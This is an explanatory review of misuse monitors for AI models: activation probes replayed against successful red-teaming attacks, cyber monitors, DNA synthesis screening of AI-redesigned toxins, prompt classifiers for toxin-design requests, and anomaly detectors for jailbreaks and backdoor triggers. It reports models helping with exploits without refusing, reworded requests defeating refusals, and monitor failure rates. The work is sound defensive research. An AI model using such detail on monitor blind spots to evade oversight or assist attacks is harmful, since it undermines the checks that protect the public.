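Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. Gray Swan's automated red-teaming agent, Shade, had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe at its 5% setting flagged all but 87, usually before Beam began its answer. If every flagged attack had been blocked, the success rate would have fallen to 0.56%. Coincidentally, the probe's false-positive rate on SWE-chat is also 0.56%.

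The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 behaviours. Without the probe, Shade had succeeded at least once for 77. More importantly, Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam but had received no feedback from the probe. The recorded attacks therefore show that the probe can catch many attempts that Beam's safeguards miss, but not how long it would remain effective against someone who could learn from its decisions.

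### Monitors for Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Cyber

Other companies have added cyber monitors to models whose own safeguards are weak or whose purpose is security work. Kimi K3 is in the first group. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the model helped with offensive cyber operations and with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. It did so without refusing, and its safeguards did not block either activity.

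A company that offers Kimi K3 as a service therefore has to supply its own protection. In October 2026 the AI research company Goodfire published an account of training and deploying cyber monitors for the model. According to Alfano and colleagues, these monitors read activations and run inside the software that serves the model, but Goodfire did not release that integration publicly. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its own probe to two widely used serving programs, which should make the approach easier to copy. Either monitor covers only the services that install it.

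OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit and to develop fixes for them, so a monitor that treated all such work as misuse would routinely flag the model's intended users. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026), lists detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity among its topics. It also says that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

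Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its general model, OpenAI had already described related safeguards. It said it had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also said retrospective testing showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The claim is plausible because the agents in that incident had been running with reduced safeguards. But a retrospective test has the same weakness as the replay of Shade's attacks, which is that agents facing the full safeguards might have behaved differently.

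An agreed scope, in which a customer lists the systems it has permission to test, could make monitoring easier. A monitor can check whether the model is working on a listed system, which is much simpler than judging whether the user means harm. But the list is only as reliable as the customer who wrote it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

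## Detecting dangerous biological requests and sequences

Biological misuse can be harder to detect than misuse involving code, because the dangerous part of an exchange may be a long string of letters that stands for a protein or a piece of DNA. A monitor can often work out what a program does by reading its code, but neither a person nor a general language model can reliably tell what such a molecule does by reading the string. Detecting biological misuse therefore involves checking conversations about biology, sequences in prompts and answers, and the output of specialised models that design biological molecules.

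### Conversations, sequences and design models

Existing detection systems cover conversations best. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's two-tier monitor both classify ordinary exchanges about biology by what the user requests and what the answer explains. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models restrict biological research queries that people could misuse, and that the company disrupted five possible cases of weapons-related use between December and August.

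A sequence is a string of letters, each standing for one chemical building block. DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for building a protein. When a user pastes a sequence into a chat, or the model writes one, a text classifier receives it with the rest of the text but may not be able to distinguish a toxin from a meaningless string. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described a deployed monitor that looks sequences up in a database or predicts what they do. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) say in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* that biological checks on a model's output take too much computation to run in real time.

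Biological design models learn from sequences and molecular structures instead of ordinary text. A scientist specifies some properties and the model proposes a protein, so there may be no conversation for a monitor to judge. Many of these models are open source, so people can run them on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of biological tools have any safeguards, which suggests that monitoring is rare even where it would be possible. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at several universities warn that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

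Google DeepMind has tried marking the output instead. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA manufacturer could use the watermark to identify where a design came from, but not whether it is dangerous, and only if the designer used a model that adds one. For designs from most models, the first automated check probably comes when somebody orders the DNA.

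### How sequence screening works

A protein design can cause physical harm only after someone makes the protein. Laboratories usually start by ordering the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, and many of these companies screen their orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Software compares the ordered DNA and the protein it encodes with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and flags any match above a threshold for further review. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense.

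According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, government databases of regulated agents are not organised by sequence, so an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has been building a shared sequence database. In 2025 the consortium set up a separate body to work with outside experts on a list of what screening should catch.

A similarity score measures how closely two strings match. Suppose the list contained the instruction CLOSE THE DOOR, and the software compared strings letter by letter, ignoring spaces. With a threshold of 80%, it would flag CHOSE THE DOOR, which matches at 11 of the 12 positions (92%) but is harmless because it isn't an instruction. But it would clear SHUT THAT DOOR, which means the same as the listed instruction and matches at only 4 positions (33%).

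Real screening tools can align sequences of different lengths, and many use a "best match" rule, which *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) explains. The software searches a large database that includes harmless sequences, and flags the order if the closest match is a sequence of concern. This still measures resemblance, which works fairly well for natural proteins because those with similar sequences usually share an ancestor and often do similar things.

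AI design weakens that link. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives a harmless example, a protein called esmGFP. An AI model designed it to glow green, and it does when scientists make it, even though its sequence differs considerably from those of natural fluorescent proteins.

The tools do well on ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several tools a test set without the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool had recall above 95% and accuracy above 97%. Many of the remaining disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern. Developers of text classifiers have the same problem with their labels.

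False alarms are a bigger nuisance. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a study of BLAST, a widely used similarity search, in which 34% of results on average wrongly indicated a resemblance to something dangerous. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (2024) found that the choice of list also matters, since the software flagged 4.5 times as many sequences when the list included sequences of concern from outside the official list of controlled agents. Of the settings tested, the similarity threshold had the largest effect.

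Because of these false alarms, companies need experts to review matches, which is expensive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, with no human analysis. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), this check was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and its backers withdrew it within months, after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did.

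### Testing the screens against AI-designed proteins

In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether four screening tools could detect proteins that might still function like known harmful ones despite having different sequences. The project began at Microsoft and grew to include DNA manufacturers and companies that make screening software. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team used open-source AI software to produce roughly 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the tools. The team did all of this work on computers.

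The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from *Science*, reports that one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, but that figure shouldn't stand for the whole industry. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues write in their preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that "not all" of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences, which suggests that some already could.

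The team kept the problem secret while the developers repaired their software. The repair took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and then went to synthesis companies worldwide. Afterwards the tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the originals.

Concentrating on these proteins makes sense because missing one that doesn't work would do no harm. But the rating is a prediction, and nobody made the proteins to test it. If it is wrong about which designs work, the 97% covers the wrong group. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that the treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past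 biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), which carries the interview, also reports that the team restricted access to its data and software and left a non-profit to decide who has a legitimate need for them.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) partly got around the problem by testing safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their results suggest that the design software they tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work but are different enough to get past the repaired tools. This is reassuring about the software available at the time, if toxins behave like the stand-ins.

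In July 2026 much of the original team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of the four repaired tools. It used 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them redesigned by AI, and 1,036 harmless ones. Two of the tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the earlier ones. Under one of the harder conditions, the tools' scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A DNA company could therefore choose a tool that works well on ordinary threats and get much weaker protection against engineered ones.

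Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired tools are effective against today's widely used design software. The evidence supports this, but mainly for designs that most of the tools could already recognise. The new test included a redesigned sequence only if at least three of the four tools had flagged its full-length version in the earlier study, so it provides little evidence about the designs they missed then. Several members of the team work for companies that make or use the tools.

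They also say that similarity screening would stop working if future software could design functioning proteins with little resemblance to known ones. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does. Researchers have begun to build such systems, but none is ready for operational use.

### Language models that write toxin sequences

Screening at a DNA company doesn't tell an AI provider what its own model has just written. Quan and colleagues studied this in August 2026 by giving 32 language models 631 requests to design toxic proteins, based on natural toxins in a public database. Counting refusals would have shown which models were willing to answer, but not whether the answers were any good. The researchers therefore put each response through three checks:

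1. A classifier decided whether the model had complied or refused.
2. If it had complied, other software extracted the sequence and estimated whether it resembled a real protein that would fold into a stable shape.
3. Another program predicted whether the protein would be toxic.

The share of requests that produced a sequence passing every check ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. Ten refused none, but their pass rates ranged from 0% to 24.4% because some were much worse than others at writing plausible proteins. One model that refused 42.3% of the requests had almost the same pass rate as another that refused none. A low pass rate can mean that the developer trained the model to refuse, or only that the model is bad at biology, in which case the next version may be more dangerous.

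Quan and colleagues also asked language models to judge the responses as text. The best model recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that had passed all three checks. This is a problem for any monitor that relies on a general language model to read answers. However, a provider's specially trained classifier might do better, and the wording around a sequence often reveals its purpose.

Their proposed safeguard, BioSafe-Guard, relies on that wording. It reads only the user's prompt and never examines a sequence, so it is a conversation monitor. The monitor is a small language model trained on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned on 300 requests for toxic proteins and 300 for harmless ones. It blocked 624 of the 631 test requests (98.9%), none of which it had seen in training. With BioSafe-Guard in place, the share of requests that led to a sequence passing every check fell to at most 0.5%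 (about 3 of 631) for every model.

It blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless protein requests, while Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier, blocked 11.3% and caught fewer harmful requests. It used only 600 examples, compared with the million labelled segments used for the Iris Cyber Probe. For a narrow and clearly defined type of request, a small amount of specialist data can be enough to outperform a much broader classifier.

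The result doesn't show how BioSafe-Guard would perform with real users. The training and test requests come from the same public database, and most of the test requests share one English template, so a classifier could score well by learning how these particular requests differ from one another. The team's comparison with a second classifier illustrates this risk. They trained it on the same 600 examples but started from a model without the biomedical background. It blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests, a lower rate than BioSafe-Guard's. But when they placed it in front of a model answering general biology questions, the model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, apparently because the classifier was blocking ordinary questions.

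BioSafe-Guard avoided this, losing at most 0.8 percentage points on the same questions. Still, the comparison shows that a low false-positive rate on 300 similar prompts is poor evidence of a low rate across the rest of biology. The sample is also too small to measure a low rate precisely. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The 631 requests also don't represent catastrophic misuse very well, because they concern toxins from bacteria and from animals such as spiders, snails and snakes, which can kill but, unlike viruses, can't spread from person to person. The harm figures are also computer predictions, because the researchers deliberately made none of the proteins. When they disguised the purpose of the requests, BioSafe-Guard's recall fell to 92.0%. In a separate test with 50 reworded requests, one model that normally refused nearly everything produced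 sequences that passed all the checks about half the time. Quan and colleagues accept that prompt filtering can't solve the problem alone, and describe their classifier as a first step.

### BioShield, an unfinished prototype

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, propose checking both the prompt and the answer. Language models would rate the current prompt for harmfulness, S, and judge from the conversation whether the user's intent is unsafe, I. The system would then combine these with the harmfulness of recent turns, H, into one risk score:

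R = αS + βH + λI

The weights α, β and λ set how much each part counts. If R reached a threshold, BioShield would first try to rewrite the prompt as a safer, more general question, and refuse if several attempts failed. A second scanner would handle the answer in a similar way. Rewriting might spare some legitimate users a refusal, but a scientist could also get an answer to a different question from the one they asked.

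Das and colleagues are still building BioShield and its dataset. In their only preliminary result, scanning prompts in context reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 22.7%, but they don't report the rate without the scanner, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also give no false-positive rate, which matters because their planned labels depend heavily on the type of work. Any question that leads to modifying the genetic code of a biological agent would get the highest harm score, though researchers also modify viruses to make vaccines. For now, BioShield still needs testing, and its results can't be compared with those of deployed monitors.

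### Can anyone validate a filter without laboratory tests?

The tests of DNA screening and BioSafe-Guard both used one computer program to judge another. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) argues that this can't provide real assurance. Whether a protein is harmful depends on its shape, what it binds to and how the body responds, and researchers can't work out most of this from the sequence alone. Only experiments can show whether a protein is harmful, but they are too slow and expensive to keep up with software that produces thousands of designs.

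To support this, Feldman and Feldman tested three programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Many viruses enter human cells by attaching to a protein on the surface, so a program that predicted such attachments might recognise a dangerous protein even if the protein resembled nothing on a list. The programs missed 4, 5 and 6 of 13 well-known pairs of viral and human proteins. These failures are more worrying because many of the pairs had been in the programs' training data.

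The test was small, with only thirteen pairs, and it included no pairs known not to interact, so it can't show how many false alarms the programs would raise. We can also learn little from it about current DNA screening, because the viruses were all well known and a similarity search should recognise their proteins easily. The test does show that these programs aren't ready to replace similarity screening, which agrees with what Wittmann and colleagues say about predicting function.

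Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should put more effort into responding to outbreaks, including developing and manufacturing treatments faster. They are right that no filter can guarantee safety, but one that stops some attempts can still be worth having. An attacker who gets a design also faces other obstacles. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University who also works in the biotechnology industry, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

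Screening at synthesis can also catch what an AI monitor missed, and it covers designs from open-weight models, whose developers can't see how people use them. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026) notes that an order reveals both what somebody wants and who they are. The sequence check doesn't fully answer Feldman and Feldman's objection, because it too is a computational filter. The customer check answers it better because it doesn't depend on predicting what a protein does. If the software misses a dangerous design, the company may still notice that the buyer has no laboratory, but only if it checks customers whose orders raised no flag.

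Few DNA orders seem to come from attackers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, told NPR that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. The referral count excludes anyone the company missed, but it suggests that nearly all flagged customers are legitimate.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

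The second check works only if companies carry it out. The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. According to Epstein and colleagues, an executive order later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but another order in 2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain.

A new US policy followed on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, says that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen sequences of 50 or more base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do its large share of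 the work.

The policy doesn't cover American buyers without federal funding or orders placed abroad. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to everyone else, and says the legislative text already exists. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. All of these frameworks still focus on lists of known agents, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026), so wider adoption would not by itself help detect proteins that resemble nothing on those lists.

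Adoption of screening remains limited, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) names cost as a major barrier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. The goals are for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming.

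## Detecting misuse that no one has labelled

The classifiers and probes described so far work best on misuse that someone thought of in advance. An anomaly detector may also catch misuse that nobody anticipated. It scores each new item by how far the item lies from a model of normal traffic and flags those that score above a threshold.

### Measuring distance from normal traffic

A monitor first has to turn each prompt or exchange into a list of numbers. These can be activations from the monitored model, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the meaning of a text. A common anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

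D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list for the new item and μ is the average list for normal items. Σ, the covariance matrix, is a square table of how much each number varies in normal traffic and how each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number.

Suppose a monitor used only two numbers per prompt, the length in hundreds of words and the count of technical terms. Normal prompts average 6 on both. Each number has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3 because longer prompts tend to contain more technical terms. If a prompt differs from these averages by a and b, the formula gives (4a² − 6ab + 4b²)/7.

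An 800-word prompt with 8 technical terms differs from the averages by 2 and 2, which gives a score of 8/7, or about 1.1. A 400-word prompt with 8 technical terms differs by −2 and 2, which gives a score of 8. Each number is equally far from its average in both prompts, but the short prompt has a rarer combination. If normal prompts followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 56% of them would score higher than the long prompt and only about 2% higher than the short one. With a threshold of 5, the monitor would flag only the short prompt, whose author might be an attacker or an expert in a hurry.

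*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this distance to the activations of a guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts. The method measures how far a new prompt lies from the average safe training example and from the average unsafe one, and keeps the smaller distance. If even the smaller distance is large, the prompt is unlike the examples the guardrail learned from, so the guardrail's verdict on it deserves less trust.

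### Other models of what is normal

A developer can also train a generative model, one that learns to produce data like its training data, and flag items to which the model assigns a low likelihood. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words badly. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that if the generative model is a single Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance is twice the negative log-likelihood, minus a constant, so both scores rank items identically. More flexible generative models can describe traffic that doesn't fit a single Gaussian.

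One-class methods learn a boundary around the normal examples and treat whatever falls outside it as anomalous. Clustering methods divide normal traffic into groups and score an item by its distance from the nearest one. This suits a chatbot with many uses, because a single average of coding requests and recipe requests may not resemble anything people ask. A Gaussian mixture model is a version of clustering in which an item can belong partly to several groups, and each group has its own average and covariance.

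### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All of these methods can run on the text alone. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks inside the model for signs that it produced an output in an unusual way, even if the output itself looks ordinary. In principle, this could reveal that a prompt had changed how the model was working, even if no one knew how the prompt did it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a deliberate quirk. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether the detectors could spot the faulty reasoning on harder questions with new names.

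Some detectors used activations, and others used estimates of how much altering particular parts of the model would change the final answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing gives 0.5. Results varied widely between tasks. The best detectors were perfect on addition, subtraction and multiplication for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, the average detector did no better than guessing, even though the quirk there was strong.

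An earlier version of the test used only one name for normal prompts and one for quirky ones. Adding more names usually made detection worse, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to the name rather than the reasoning. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and tests. The anomalies in their test were also wrong answers to simple questions, which is very different from a user extracting weapons advice.

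*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much labels help. Its detector tracks how activations change from one layer to the next to find hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time against the version without labels and 5.6% of the time against the best classifier trained on labelled examples of other attacks. The gap is fairly small, but these attacks require someone to plant a hidden trigger in the model beforehand, whereas most misuse needs only a request.

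### When unfamiliar data gets a higher likelihood

Likelihood can fail as an anomaly score, even though it seems the most natural choice because a good model of normal data ought to give unfamiliar data a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers.

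Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model, which was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, needed about 3,300 fewer bits on average to encode a house number than a new photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. The effect appeared in three types of generative model and throughout training, but a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

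*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. A biased coin shows how the most likely outcome can also be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Normal sequences contain roughly 90 heads, because there are vastly more of these sequences, even though each one is less likely than all heads.

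In the follow-up paper *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whether an input's likelihood was typical of normal data instead of merely high. This solved several of the difficult cases from the earlier paper, but not all.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account. A model can assign a very high probability density to a region but almost never generate anything from it, because the region is so small. The researchers estimated the region's size from the number of directions in which the data around an image can vary, and accepted an image as normal only if both this number and the likelihood were high. The method matched or beat the best earlier results from the same generative models.

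These remedies make likelihood more useful, but they have not solved the problem. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reduce the failure. Most of this work concerns images.

A more obvious weakness of perplexity on text is that a clearly written dangerous question is easy to predict. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity monitor on twelve families of jailbreaks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On three of four models, it caught every prompt in one family, which used strange-looking text. Averaged over all twelve families, it caught only 12% to 25% of prompts, depending on the model.

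### Unusual requests and dangerous ones

An anomaly detector is useful only to the extent that harmful requests are unusual. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to work. This is plausible for jailbreaks made of strange text, but less so for a harmful request that resembles ordinary technical work. The argument also doesn't address false alarms on original research, which is unusual almost by definition.

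Detection also depends on which numbers describe each item. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by distance in its activations. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier hadn't needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat. In larger tests, keeping only the most relevant dimensions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a developer can't choose those dimensions without examples of the unfamiliar data, and the dimensions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar data made other kinds harder to detect. A misuse monitor could have the same trouble if its activations don't reflect the difference between, say, research on a vaccine and research on a weapon.

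Ganguly and colleagues applied their argument in T3, a system trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three embedding models turn each prompt into numbers. T3 then describes the prompt by its position among the nearest safe examples and scores that description with a one-class method or a Gaussian mixture. The table shows the share of safe prompts each monitor would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 are classifiers trained on labelled harmful content.

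| Harmful test set | T3, one-class | T3, mixture | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| AdvBench (blunt harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 15.8% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| HarmBench (varied harmful requests) | 58.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (requests close to harmless ones) | 87.6% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 91.0% |

T3 is excellent on offensive posts but poor on the harder sets. Of the four sets, HarmBench is the closest to catastrophic misuse, since it includes requests about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. On HarmBench, T3 would flag more than half of all safe prompts, and Llama Guard 3 did considerably better.

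Even the good results may owe a lot to how the test was built. The safe prompts came from the same collections as T3's training data, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. T3 could therefore score well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions to a chatbot. Ganguly and colleagues also report that when the normal data consisted of mathematics problems, nearly all the methods they tried easily detected text about philosophy, literature and cooking. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on its subject, but it shows how readily these methods respond to topic.

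When the safe and harmful examples came from one source and differed only slightly, no method, including T3, did significantly better than chance. T3 did detect one set of jailbreaks written to resemble innocent questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, so it can catch some harmful prompts that look ordinary. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions, and suggest combining it with a monitor that reasons about intent.

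### Adding an anomaly score to a classifier

It is hard to test a monitor on unseen misuse because most existing classifiers have already learned from huge safety datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, which they kept for testing. One kind was jailbreaks, and the others were faults of the model itself, such as extreme flattery, lying about tool calls and writing insecure code.

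One study trained a classifier, then added an anomaly score to its output. The score came from perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations, or both. The study set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data. It also translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless material.

| Monitor | Recall, average of seven failures | Recall, jailbreaks | Recall, insecure code | Harmless Swahili flagged |
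| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The large improvement on jailbreaks is the best evidence here that anomaly detection can catch attacks missing from a classifier's training data. In another set of models, the best combination built on a small model did at least as well as a classifier 20 times its size. Training the classifier on more kinds of failure was less reliable, and helped with only some of the kinds still left out.

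The last two columns are much less encouraging. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation and almost none of the insecure code. Both were unfamiliar, but the unfamiliarity measured from the activations had little to do with danger. Perplexity has a different weakness, because averaging it over a whole conversation dilutes the effect of a few odd tokens. Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of dilution in probes that average their scores over long prompts.

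Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score cut the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can remove harmless anomalies as they find them. But a provider would have to repeat this for every new language, product and field of research, and have someone check each time that the unfamiliar traffic is harmless.

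### False alarms on real users' prompts

The 1% limit in that experiment applies only to conversations that resemble the training data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such limits hold for real users' prompts. They evaluated perplexity and four detectors that use a model's internal computations, on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. It flags a prompt if the pattern of these comparisons across the model's layers differs from the usual pattern for harmless prompts.

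With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. On Llama-2, MTK's average recall over the twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, average recall was only 12.5%, despite an AUROC of 0.935.

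None of the four internal detectors averaged above 41.6% recall at the 1% limit on any model. The best result came from a linear probe trained on labelled examples, so avoiding labels gave no advantage here. The study used published attacks that didn't adapt to the detectors. Recall here is the share of attack prompts that a detector recognised, whether or not they produced anything harmful. The team read 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

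The choice of reference prompts had large and unpredictable effects. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of the attacks in one family. After Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples resembling that family, MTK caught all of those attacks, but its average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall on the target family and cut average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A provider that updated such a monitor after each new attack would need to retest it on all the old ones.

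Classifiers trained on labelled examples also struggle with unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested several on malicious prompts from a range of sources. A classifier from Deepset detected 99.8% of them but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. One from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it detected none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the attacks hidden in outside material that a model reads.

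A monitor might do better by examining a series of prompts together. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) presents a test that raises an alarm when a stream of prompts probably didn't come from the attack methods a provider already knows. Adding this test to MTK or to Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier, caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded, a modest but useful gain. The test is better suited to detecting a new technique that many people start using at once than a single careful attacker.

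### What researchers have not yet measured

None of these experiments measured catastrophic misuse in real traffic. Some used real users' prompts, but only as examples of harmless use, and the attacks came from published collections or from the researchers themselves. The results therefore show how well the detectors recognise certain jailbreaks and model failures, but not how many real attempts to build a weapon or prepare a cyberattack they would find.

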